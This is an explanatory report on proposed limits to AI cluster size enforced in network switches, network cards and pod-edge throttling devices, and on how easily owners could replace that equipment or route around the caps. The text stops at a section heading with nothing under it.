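# Limits on AI Cluster Size in Network Switches, and Whether Replacement Networking Defeats Them

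## What connects the chips in an AI cluster, and why limit it?

Limits on AI cluster size are proposed restrictions on how many AI chips can work together on one job, especially training a large model. An AI cluster is a group of these chips, more than 100,000 in the largest cases, connected by a network that moves data among them fast enough for them to act as one machine. Some proposals would build the limit into the chips, and others into the network's switches and network cards. A limit in the network could apply to chips already in use, but it would depend on equipment that the chips' owner might replace.

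The network matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model (the numbers that training adjusts) take up about 200 gigabytes (GB), and that training it takes four to ten times as much memory. One of the newest chips from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, holds 288 GB. One chip would also be too slow. The same tutorial roughly estimates that even a 1.3-billion-parameter model would need more than three years on a single chip to process a trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read text.

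### The path of a gradient

In each training step, every chip runs the model on some text, measures the error and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, used to adjust that parameter to reduce the error. The chips exchange their gradients and add them up, adjust the parameters and start the next step. The switches, network cards, cables and software that make this exchange possible are the cluster's fabric.

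A chip in a rack of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation, first sends the gradients it computes over the scale-up network, the very fast links among the chips of one server or rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, joins all 72 chips in the rack and gives each of them 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's technical description of the platform. Clusters often sum the gradients within a server or rack before sending only the result to the rest of the cluster, and the NVLink switches can do part of the adding as the data pass through.

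To leave the rack, the gradient goes through a network card into the scale-out network, which joins servers and racks into a cluster. Inside the server, network cards share a general-purpose connection called PCI Express (PCIe) with storage and the main processor. Using remote direct memory access (RDMA), the card reads the data directly from the chip's memory, and the card at the far end writes it directly into another chip's memory, with little involvement from the main processors. InfiniBand is a network designed for RDMA, and ordinary Ethernet can also carry it through a standard called RoCE.

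The gradient then passes through the switches. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta arranges them in a RoCE cluster that spans several buildings. One layer of switches serves each rack, a second joins the racks of a zone, and a third joins the zones and the buildings. Every layer adds delay. A message to another rack in the zone takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Capacity also drops between zones, where the links can carry only 1/2.8 of what the chips below could send at full speed. On the other side, the gradient descends through the same layers to the memory of a chip in another rack.

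| Component | What it joins | Rate, 2026 generation | Rate, generation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 | chips within a rack | 3.6 TB/s per chip | 1.8 TB/s per chip |
| PCIe Gen6 | chips, processor and cards in a server | 256 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| ConnectX-9 network card | a chip and the scale-out network | 1.6 Tb/s per chip | 0.8 Tb/s per chip |
| BlueField-4 DPU | a server and its storage and control services | 0.8 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s |
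| Spectrum-6 switch chip | racks and other switches | 102.4 Tb/s in total | 51.2 Tb/s in total |

These are the manufacturer's figures, and NVIDIA still marks those for NVLink 6 as preliminary. Network cards and switches are rated in bits (Tb/s), but NVLink and PCIe are rated in bytes (TB/s or GB/s), and a byte is eight bits. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* mistakenly lists the ConnectX-9 card at 1.6 TB/s, eight times its real rate. NVLink's figure also counts both directions together. In the same units, a chip can send about 1.8 TB/s to other chips in the rack and 0.2 TB/s to everything beyond it, a ratio of nine to one.

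The DPU in the table, also called a SmartNIC, is a network card with its own processor. It can filter, measure or throttle traffic regardless of what the server's software does, which is why it appears in proposals for enforcing limits.

Other chipmakers put the boundary between the two networks in a different place. The Substack writer nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that Google can connect more than 9,000 of its own chips before it needs the scale-out network, so a whole frontier training run could take place without using that network. A rule that covered only the scale-out network would take effect at 72 chips for an NVIDIA cluster but only at thousands for a Google cluster.

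### Four ways to divide the work

Developers split a training run among chips in several ways at once, and each puts a different load on the network. Avesani and colleagues work through three of these methods for a very small model of 128 million parameters on eight chips.

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Before each update, the copies combine their gradients in an all-reduce, which sums the gradients and returns the total to each copy. This exchange happens only once per update, but it is as large as the model, here 256 megabytes (MB). It usually runs over the scale-out network.

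Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers and puts each block on a different chip. Each chip sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next chip, and gradients come back the other way. In the example, each boundary carries about 50 MB in each direction for every batch of text. Only neighbours exchange data, so this traffic can also run between servers.

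Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer across chips, which must then combine their partial results four times per layer. In the example, the forward pass requires an all-reduce over 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds. That is more than 30 GB per second for a model about three thousand times smaller than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

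Expert parallelism is used in models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called "experts", of which each token uses only a few. The chips send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts, then collect the results. In both exchanges, any chip may need to reach any other. NVLink carries this traffic where possible. When a developer spreads the experts over many chips, some of it goes over InfiniBand instead, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out.

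At Meta, tensor parallelism likewise stays on the fastest links and data parallelism takes the longest routes. Si and colleagues add that data-parallel transfers, though large, often happen while the chips compute. A limit on traffic between racks would therefore leave tensor parallelism unaffected and restrict mainly data parallelism, the usual way to add thousands more chips to a run.

### Copies that train and copies that serve

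A company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of it. These copies don't need to exchange data with each other, because their parameters no longer change and the answer to one user doesn't affect the answer to another. During training, however, the copies have to exchange gradients so that they are identical again after every update. Otherwise they would become separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

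*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how much more bandwidth training needs than serving users, using Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The estimate assumes groups of 128 chips, with each group holding one copy of the model. In training, a group must send and receive about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way. A group serving users takes in about 40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each, or 85 kilobytes per second. The training rate is about 1.5 million times higher.

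In practice the gap is narrower, because commercial services wrap every token in a message of around 250 bytes and newer serving systems produce more tokens. nacicankaya estimates 96 MB/s for 256 chips serving a model the way the Chinese developer DeepSeek does. That makes 48 MB/s for 128 chips, so the Llama gradient traffic is roughly 2,700 times as large. An operator could also reduce the traffic leaving the group by adding the wrapping outside it. The models differ, so the ratio is only accurate to an order of magnitude, but it still leaves a wide margin for a rule.

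The margin exists only between copies of a model, because the chips within a copy of a large model exchange activations much as training chips do. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about ten chips can hold a leading model of 2024, but that serving may be most efficient on around 128. DeepSeek has spread one kind of serving unit over 18 servers, or 144 chips. To avoid hindering serving, a limit has to allow groups of that size.

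### The idea of a limit

The governance idea follows from this contrast. A limit would let chips communicate freely within a pod, a group with fast internal links, but restrict what passes between pods. Serving would continue, as would any training that fits in one pod, but a run that needs thousands of chips would become impractically slow. Scher and Thiergart aim to make such a run take about a hundred times as long, though they do not expect a limit to make large training impossible.

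A limit on cluster size constrains how much computing power can work on one model at the same time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, notes that a threshold can refer either to processing speed or to the total amount of computation. A cap on cluster size limits speed directly, but it limits the total only because developers will not wait decades for a larger computation to finish.

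Researchers have discussed such limits for several years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as one example of an enforcement tool. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms, a fixed set of chips that may communicate at high speed only with one another and a cap that an authority can adjust. These limits are still proposals and prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty hardware mechanisms, rates networking limits inside chips as speculative and limits in outside equipment as "near-term", meaning the latter need engineering but no new science.

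### Who would impose it, and on whom

Export authorities might want a limit so that foreign customers could buy chips to serve models without being able to assemble a supercomputer from them. Ansari traces an early version of this idea to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls. Under that version, chips would communicate at less than 1 GB/s with anything outside an authorized pod. Domestic regulators might want a limit for developers without a licence for large training runs, and treaty partners might want one as proof of restraint. Scher and Thiergart have the treaty use in mind, with the United States and China as their example, and they like it because an inspector can check cables and switches without seeing a model's code, weights or data. O'Gara and colleagues add that chip companies could use such controls to hold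 buyers to the terms of sale.

A limit that works against one opponent may be useless against another, because they differ in what they can buy or build. A company under a domestic rule can order almost any network equipment on the market, but its purchases leave records, inspectors can visit, and its staff can report violations. An export customer has fewer suppliers but far less to fear from inspection, since the exporting government usually has no one on site after the sale. A state can do more than either. It can commission its own switches, tamper with the ones it has, and order its companies to help. Scher and Thiergart design for a state opponent. Ansari argues that against states, it is realistic to rely on equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but not on equipment that makes tampering impossible.

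### Three ways around a limit

In this report, a fabric is "governed" if its devices enforce or report a limit set by someone other than the owner. It is "unmanaged" if that party does not control it, even if the owner manages it closely. An owner who wants a large run despite a limit might try three things, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

The owner might replace the governed fabric with an unmanaged one that is just as fast, so training would not slow down. The owner would still have to buy and install the equipment and risk discovery. This option therefore depends on who sells such equipment and whether it works with the chips.

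If nothing that fast is available, the owner might settle for a slower substitute. The run still works, but the chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it can take months longer. A 20% longer run would hardly deter anyone who had already bought the chips, but one that took 100 times as long would.

The owner might instead leave the cap in place and change the training method. In low-communication training, groups of chips work separately and synchronize rarely, so traffic between pods stays under the cap and an inspection of the cables finds nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart allow for this by supposing methods that send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which would cut the 131 GB/s in the Llama example to 13 MB/s. They call this adjustment rough. If it is close to right, such a run needs less bandwidth than the 48 MB/s of serving traffic in its usual wrapping, so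 a cap loose enough to let that traffic through unchanged would also let the training through.

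## How could switches and network cards cap the size of a cluster?

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of such a cap to January 2024, when Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed what they called a fixed set. According to its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, their working paper was about "Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" from export controls under numbers 3A090 and 4A090, the American categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. A manufacturer that built the limit into a chip could sell that chip to customers whom the rules would otherwise exclude.

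In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to communicate at high speed only with the others. In the enforcement method O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip would rely on a root of trust, a small protected circuit with a secret key and code that the owner cannot change. The chips would test for altered firmware and for extra chips in the pod, and would stop working if they detected either. But chips in large clusters fail regularly, and their replacements are not part of the original set. The pod needs some way to admit replacements, which an owner could try to exploit to make the pod bigger. O'Gara and colleagues leave that problem open.

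Their adjustable cap is more flexible. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It also limits how many partners it can have, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can change that limit. If the regulator lowers it, the chips receive the new limit at their next periodic check and cut connections. A developer with a licence for a large run could have the limit raised for that run. However, changing the limit requires a channel for instructions, which an attacker could try to forge. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether designers can secure this channel even against "moderately resourced actors".

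Both designs need new chips, so neither covers the chips that companies have already installed. Scher and Thiergart propose a version for existing hardware, in which workers would regroup the chips into pods and slow the connections between pods. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and inspectors with physical access to the data center.

The retrofit moves the limit from the chip to the equipment between the pods. A chip in a fixed set refuses to exchange data with anything not on its list, but an ordinary chip will exchange data with anything its server connects it to. Inspectors therefore have to make sure that no connection between pods bypasses that equipment.

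*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests an even simpler retrofit, which is to replace the fast cables between racks with copper ones that run at internet speeds. By its figures, that would cut the connection speed from about 400 GB/s to 100 MB/s. An inspector could check the cables by eye, without having to trust any firmware, but would have to keep checking that nobody had plugged the old ones back in.

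### Counting chips and measuring traffic

Switches and network cards are badly placed to enforce a limit on the number of chips in a cluster, which is the obvious form for a rule about cluster size. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, this equipment receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. A switch at the top of a rack has a cable to each server below it and some cables to the layer above. The information at its ports is the same whether that upper layer leads to one more rack or to a thousand.

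Traffic volume doesn't reveal the size of the cluster either. In a common form of all-reduce, the participants form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With N participants, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is 1.75 times for 8 participants, 1.98 times for 128 and 1.9998 times for 10,000. A switch next to one participant therefore carries almost the same traffic per training step whether the run has a few dozen participants or many thousands.

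A switch could count distant machines by the addresses in packets, but the count would be unreliable because the owner assigns those addresses and one machine can relay data for many others. A reliable count needs chips that can prove their identity, as in the adjustable cap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest instead encrypting everything that leaves a chip and issuing keys only for approved partners, which also depends on the chip.

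Limiting the speed of data between pods avoids this difficulty. Inspectors count the chips in a pod when they approve it, and from then on a device at the pod's boundary only has to measure how much data crosses, without any information about the rest of the cluster. The proposals for existing hardware therefore cap the traffic between pods and let a company own as many pods as it likes.

### Management software

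Cluster operators already run software that holds most of the information a regulator would want. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA products. Chips use the NCCL library to perform an all-reduce, so NCCL has a list of the chips in each job. UFM manages an InfiniBand network and keeps a map of it, and DCGM monitors the chips. Software at this level could count the chips in a job and block the job from starting if there were too many.

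However, the owner controls this software. NCCL's source code is public, for example, so an owner could delete a limit from it. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could mandate such software without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it. They also note that data centers mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools, so a regulator would need a version for every combination.

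Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a software monitor and tested what it could detect. They rented two servers with two A100s each (an NVIDIA chip from 2020), connected them by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, and installed a small program on both that reported the network counters every 15 seconds. Traffic between the servers was 2 to 3 GB/s during training and averaged around 10 KB/s during text serving, so the monitor could easily tell the two apart. It also flagged a run that used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method.

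The cluster was very small, with four chips, and the models were small too. A more serious weakness is that the owner's machines run the program and produce the reports, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable." The program also takes readings every 15 seconds, so a short burst between two readings would not set off the speed alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin added a second alarm for total volume, set at 2 GB per hour.

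By one estimate, a company could install monitors and limiters of this kind in a couple of person-weeks. That is little enough work for a company that wants to demonstrate restraint voluntarily. A domestic regulator might accept these devices if auditors could inspect the machines, but they would do very little to constrain a state that intends to cheat.

### Switches and their firmware

A switch forwards every packet between the servers attached to it, so it can measure the traffic on each port exactly. It can also slow a port down, drop packets for particular addresses or turn the port off. Operators already use these functions every day, so slowing traffic to a set rate would need no new invention.

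It is harder for an outside authority to control the limit. The manufacturer writes the firmware, but the owner installs it and chooses the settings, which normally include any rate limit. The authority would need firmware that the owner could not replace and a limit that the owner could not edit. O'Gara and colleagues also ask how a restriction in networking equipment could avoid disrupting work unrelated to AI, since the same models of switch are used in many kinds of data center.

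In many AI clusters, a server's eight network cards connect to eight different switches, so no single switch carries all of a pod's traffic. A cap on the whole pod would need either a separate small allowance for each switch or a trusted way for the switches to add up their readings. Separate allowances are simpler, but they waste capacity when traffic is uneven.

Speed can also be an obstacle. At Tech Field Day, where suppliers present products to network engineers, Cisco acknowledged that its "smart" switches, which have built-in security functions, cannot keep up with servers that send 400 or 800 Gb/s. Cisco's solution is to move the firewall into a DPU inside each server, so it was making a case for its own product. A firewall also has to compare packets with a long list of rules, which is much harder than counting bytes and discarding the excess. Cisco's difficulty is therefore stronger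 evidence against inspecting the contents of fast traffic than against a simple speed cap.

### Network cards with their own processors

A DPU can slow or block a server's traffic regardless of what the server's own software requests. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes one service that routes traffic on the card's own processor cores and another that examines snippets of the server's memory for signs of an attack. A card with access to memory could give a regulator evidence about which programs were running as well as how much data they sent. A treaty partner would probably object to a foreign-controlled card that could read its servers' memory.

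A card's place in the network matters as much as its capabilities. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers, gradients leave through the ConnectX-9 network cards, while the BlueField-4 DPU connects the server to storage and control services. A cap on the DPU's own traffic would therefore miss the gradients. NVIDIA's Astra architecture closes part of this gap by giving the DPU dedicated connections to the ConnectX-9 cards, through which it can configure and manage them.

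NVIDIA designed Astra for cloud companies, which want to rent out entire servers without giving customers control of the network. Regulators similarly want to prevent the people running a job from changing the network's rules. But Astra gives the cloud company control of the network, and a limit on cluster size would often apply to that company. The manufacturer would therefore have to give some of that control to an outside authority.

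Amodo, which has also built prototype network taps, tried this in 2026. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it used DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the servers that slide into a rack. They consider the work a success and evidence for the approach. They report no speeds and no attempts to defeat the limit, so the work is evidence that a DPU can limit a server's bandwidth, but not that the limit would hold if the server's owner tried to get around it.

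A limit on each tray works better for some clusters than others. In a rack like Vera Rubin's, NVLink connects all 72 chips without using the network cards, so a DPU could slow everything that leaves through those cards and the rack would still work as one pod. Older servers with NVIDIA H100 chips connect only eight chips by NVLink, so a pod of 128 needs 16 servers with fast network connections to each other. The DPU in each server would have to rely on a list of addresses to let traffic to the other 15 through at full speed and slow the rest. Putting the cap at the edge of the pod would be simpler for these clusters.

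### A separate device at the edge of the pod

A dedicated throttling device measures the traffic between a pod and the outside and slows it when it exceeds a limit. The owner needs to configure switches and network cards because they also do other work, but the throttling device does not have to be configurable by the owner. It has no information about what happens inside the pod and needs none. It also does not have to read the data, so the owner can encrypt everything that passes through.

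AMD already sells similar hardware, a DPU called Pensando Salina. It can work as an inline device that draws power from a server but has no other connection to it. The server needs no special software, and operators manage the card over the network. Several cards can also go into a separate box that serves a group of servers. AMD recommends this setup where bandwidth and delay matter less, and a capped pod's slow connection is such a case.

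Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* presents a complete design built around such a device. Each pod is a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips from the generation before Vera Rubin, with just enough memory to serve a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which Lucid estimates at about 6 trillion parameters. The device limits the pod to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. If two sides don't trust each other to control the firmware, Lucid proposes that each build its own device and that the traffic pass through both. Neither side could then raise the limit alone, but either could still cut the pod off, so each would have to trust the other not to shut down its service.

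The design adds a router that sends each incoming request to a pod chosen at random. Pods may not contact each other directly. To reach one particular pod out of 100, the owner would have to send a message 100 times on average, and each attempt would use up part of the allowance. The router does not affect data leaving the pods, so an outside program can collect their results freely but has trouble sending anything back to a chosen pod.

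Lucid estimates that training a model ten times the size of Fable in such pods would take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. Claude generated the analysis behind this estimate, and Lucid has not yet built or attacked the system. Raising the cap from 1 Gb/s to 10 Gb/s would lower the minimum from 350 times to 35. Lucid concedes that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than today's largest, because a larger share of such a model fits into one pod.

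Companies would have to change how they serve their models. A pod could no longer search the web or run code itself, so a program outside the pod would have to do this and send back the results. Because routing is random, successive messages in a conversation would usually reach different pods, so each request would have to include the whole conversation and the new pod would have to process it from the start. Lucid includes this repetition in its bandwidth estimate and concludes that a compliant company would not notice the cap, but the repeated processing would still take up chip time.

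### How low the cap has to be

Scher and Thiergart place their cap between the two data rates in their Llama example, 131 GB/s for training and 85 KB/s for serving. In training, every pod of 128 H100s exchanges 812 GB of gradients in each 6.2-second step, because the model has about 406 billion parameters and the gradient for each takes two bytes. The serving rate assumes that each token is sent only as its ID number, which takes 17 bits because Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

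A cap could be set almost anywhere in the wide gap between those two rates, but better training methods will narrow that gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold cut in training traffic, from sending a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. Training would then need about 13 MB/s (105 Mb/s). Their illustrative cap is 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s), which is nearly one and a half times what serving needs but less than a hundredth of what training would need even after that cut.

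At 1 Mb/s, one exchange of gradients would take 75 days uncompressed, or 18 hours if compressed to a hundredth of its size (8.1 GB). The chips need only about ten minutes to compute the hundred steps between exchanges, so even with compression they would be idle more than 99% of the time unless the developer found a way to exchange even less.

Loading the model would also take 75 days, because its parameters take up as much space as the gradients. A cap this low makes a pod useless for serving unless there is a high-speed exception for loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into the same problem on a small scale, when loading a model broke their 1 MB/s limit before the permitted work had begun. They suggest judging traffic by its total over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or first copying the model to a server that the inspectors trust, which would check it and pass it on. The last would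 be the safest, but it would require someone to examine the model's parameters, and avoiding that is a great attraction of a bandwidth cap.

An exception for loading need not enable training, as long as it covers only incoming data. Training also requires each pod to send gradients out, and with outgoing data still limited to 1 Mb/s, the compressed exchange would take 18 hours. An exception that covered both directions, even for an hour a day, would be far more dangerous, because the fast cables between racks can carry 400 GB/s, enough to send all 812 GB more than 1,700 times in an hour.

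The estimate of how much bandwidth serving needs is already out of date. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per chip as the upper end of what recent hardware achieves with DeepSeek-R1, about 30 times the rate that Scher and Thiergart assumed for Llama. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 chips then needs 1.4 MB/s, or 11.5 Mb/s. That is over ten times the 1 Mb/s cap and slightly above the range of 1 to 10 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Training the same model would need roughly 134 GB/s in each direction. The ratio between training and serving has therefore dropped from about 1.5 million to about 93,000. That still leaves plenty of room for a cap between the two, but a cap fixed in 2024 would now be slowing legitimate work, so whoever sets the limit needs a secure way to raise it.

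The 1 Mb/s cap is also based on plain text in its most compact form. Lucid allows about 4 bytes for each token of ordinary text, and three times that with packaging. At the 40,000 tokens per second of the Llama example, packaged text would take about 480 KB/s, nearly four times the cap, so companies would have to send bare token numbers across the boundary. Images need more bandwidth. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a server produce one image every two seconds, its traffic peaked at 700 KB/s, more than five times the cap for an entire 128-chip pod.

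| Proposal | Where the cap applies | Cap | Share per chip | Time to load an 812 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | rack, equal to about 100 H100s | 0.8 Mb/s | 8 kb/s | 94 days |
| Scher and Thiergart | pod of 128 H100s | 1 Mb/s | 8 kb/s | 75 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin (tested limit) | server with 2 A100s | 8 Mb/s | 4 Mb/s | 9 days |
| Lucid Computing | rack of 72 chips | 1,000 Mb/s | 14 Mb/s | 1.8 hours |

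The last two columns are calculated from the caps by division. Lucid's limit per chip is almost 1,800 times as high as Scher and Thiergart's. Lucid based its limit on the heaviest legitimate traffic it could think of. A rack can take in at most about 450,000 tokens of text per second, which is 5 to 6 MB/s with packaging, but a stream of images could reach 60 MB/s. Doubling that gives roughly 1 Gb/s. At that speed, even Lucid's 6-trillion-parameter model would load in about 13 hours, so companies could manage without an exception.

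The higher cap cannot stop training by itself. Lucid's 1 Gb/s is more than nine times the 105 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart allow for an efficient run of Llama's size. Lucid's design therefore also relies on small pods and random routing, but small pods hinder training only if the model is too large for them. Scher and Thiergart's cap can stop training without these measures, but it restricts the pods to serving text. Neither design would suit a regulator who wanted to permit image generation and also stop medium-sized training runs.

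### Links that bypass the cap

All the network designs assume that every fast path out of a pod passes through the governed device. A low cap makes this assumption very hard to meet. One ordinary 100 Gb/s link that inspectors missed would carry 100,000 times as much as a 1 Mb/s cap allows. Many servers also have a separate port for remote management, often rated at 1 Gb/s, which could still carry more than nine times what Scher and Thiergart's improved training method needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's program covered only the main network card and PCIe, and they say a complete monitor would have to include every network card and the management networks.

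O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner could get around the cap with a few compromised devices. The chips in each pod can add up their gradients internally, so only the total has to reach the other pods, and the compromised devices could carry it across. If tampering is expensive, defeating a network limit would therefore cost less than defeating a limit built into every chip. Data can also leave a chip over PCIe, pass through the server's main processor and continue by another route. O'Gara and colleagues expect that detour to slow training, and suggest adding delay to PCIe to slow it further.

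The designers therefore rely on inspection. Lucid calls for cameras, special server enclosures, random visits and countermeasures against wireless transmission. Inspectors would open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts. Lucid has not fully worked out what a real deployment would require. If an inspector misses something, the chips themselves would not enforce the cap, because unlike the chips in a fixed set, they work with any compatible network card. The cap holds only while the governed device is the only fast connection to the outside.

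## Which parts of the network can an owner replace?

An owner who wants to get around a limit in network equipment needs a second fast path between the chips. Whether one is available depends on who else makes the equipment, whether it follows a published standard, and whether the AI chips check what they are attached to. Many companies make parts for the scale-out network, which work together because they follow common standards. But the scale-up network inside an NVIDIA rack needs switches that only NVIDIA makes. The proposals for existing hardware mostly limit traffic between pods, which normally runs over the scale-out network, so they rely on the layer an owner can replace most easily.

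| Part | Companies that make a current version | Published standard | Does the AI chip check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switches | one | no | in effect, because only NVLink devices can connect |
| Scale-up switches for other makers' chips | several, most of them new to the market | yes | depends on the chip |
| Network cards | at least three | yes | not normally |
| InfiniBand switches | one large supplier | yes | no |
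| Ethernet switches | at least four chip designers and more switch makers | yes | no |
| Cables and optical modules | many | mostly | no |
| Switch operating systems | many, some of them free | partly | no |

### Switches between the racks

An AI chip sends data to the switches that join racks through a network card, which wraps the data in standard packets. Any switch that follows the standard can forward these packets. If the owner moved the cables from a governed switch to an unmanaged one, an ordinary chip would not detect the change.

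A few years ago, owners had less choice. InfiniBand is a published standard, but NVIDIA is the only large supplier of fast InfiniBand switches. In late 2023, InfiniBand had over 80% of the market for AI cluster networks, according to the research firm Dell'Oro Group, quoted in ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). In 2025, Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026).

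InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but Ethernet kept about two-thirds of the market, according to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report*. Dell'Oro attributes much of InfiniBand's growth to upgrades of existing data centers. Operators evidently replace the network in working facilities, although some may have replaced the servers too. In the second quarter, Dell'Oro found that Ethernet had extended its lead.

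Less of the market is independent of NVIDIA than Ethernet's share suggests, because NVIDIA also sells Ethernet switches. NVIDIA and Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, together had nearly half of Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters in 2025. If they split those sales about evenly, NVIDIA had roughly a sixth of the whole market through Ethernet and almost a third through InfiniBand. A rule that reached only NVIDIA would then have covered about half of new switches by value, leaving the other half available as substitutes.

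NVIDIA's position in Ethernet has grown stronger since. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches*, reports that IDC, another research firm, ranked NVIDIA first in data center Ethernet revenue for the first time in early 2026. In the narrower market of AI clusters, Dell'Oro still ranked Celestica slightly ahead of NVIDIA, followed by Arista and then Cisco.

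The other brands are also less independent than they look. Broadcom sells "merchant" chips to any company that wants to build a switch, and Celestica and Arista both use them. Counting chip designers therefore gives a better idea of the available choice than counting brands. At the top speed of 102.4 Tb/s, Broadcom has the Tomahawk 6, NVIDIA has the Spectrum-6, and Marvell launched the Teralynx T100 in June 2026, according to Carroll, the editor of Converge Digest. Cisco also designs its own switch chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric* describes bandwidth as "reaching parity" across such chips, with suppliers now competing on how long the slowest messages take.

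For the scale-out network, then, a company that has to give up one supplier's switches can find others that are just as fast.

### The software on a switch

An owner can sometimes remove a limit by replacing the switch's operating system and keeping the hardware. Large cloud companies often buy the two separately. The best-known open operating system for switches is SONiC, which Microsoft released in 2016 and the Linux Foundation now hosts. It uses a common interface to the switch chip, so much the same software works on chips from Broadcom, Marvell, NVIDIA and others. Meta has its own system, FBOSS.

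Separating the operating system from the switch is most common among the companies that a limit on large training runs would target. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, associates the practice with "a hyperscaler and cloud builder", meaning the companies with the largest data centers. Most ordinary businesses buy the two together. Celestica's lead in AI clusters reflects this practice, since its main customers are cloud companies that want hardware built to order.

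If a regulator persuaded Arista or Cisco to put a speed cap in their operating systems, an owner could run SONiC on similar hardware instead. A cap would be harder to remove if it were below the operating system, in the chip's own firmware or circuits. A manufacturer could also use secure boot, which makes a switch refuse software without an approved signature. But cloud companies buy open switches because they want to change the software themselves, so they would have a commercial reason to prefer suppliers that did not lock their switches.

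### Network cards

If the limit is in the network cards, replacing the switches does not remove it, and the owner has to replace a card for every chip or two. Fast alternatives are available for cards too. Broadcom's Thor Ultra runs at 800 Gb/s and supports RoCE. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) lists the same speed for AMD's Vulcano card and says that the company's newest racks can use enough of these cards to provide 2.4 Tb/s per chip, one and a half times what NVIDIA's Vera Rubin provides. AMD also offers a 400 Gb/s card, the Pollara, for clusters that are already running.

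All these cards connect to the server over PCIe. NVIDIA chips do not normally require an NVIDIA card. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, has an interface that lets other companies add support for their own networks. Amazon has used this interface for years to connect NVIDIA chips through network cards it designed.

However, NVIDIA has been moving the network card closer to the chip. Its HGX B300 server design builds the cards into the same board as the chips, and in Vera Rubin racks the cards are part of a densely packed, liquid-cooled tray. In older servers, the owner can treat the card as a separate component. Replacing it in the newer designs could mean re-engineering part of thousands of servers, and inspectors or technicians might notice that work.

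This makes cards a somewhat better place than switches for a limit on new equipment, but an owner could still attach another card to any free PCIe connection.

### Cables and optical modules

Cables and optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for longer distances, are the easiest parts to replace. Several manufacturers make modules in each standard shape, and companies can mix generations. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* mentions advice from the supplier FS.com that 1.6 Tb/s equipment can share fiber and rack pathways with existing 800 Gb/s equipment. Some switches check a module's brand, but the switch maker imposes that restriction and the AI chip is not involved.

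An owner could therefore defeat a limit that relies on slow copper cables by replacing them with cheap, widely available parts. Dell'Oro expects manufacturers, led by NVIDIA, to build more optics directly into the switch. That would leave fewer separate modules to control or replace, though an owner could still replace the whole switch.

Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers of optical modules, which has drawn the US government's attention. *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (Morales, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House wanted to restrict Chinese networking technology in data centers before the end of the year. China said it would respond if necessary. Such restrictions would have a different purpose from a limit on cluster size. They might make a replacement network more expensive for an American company, but they would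 leave more of the same parts for China's own data centers.

### The links inside a rack

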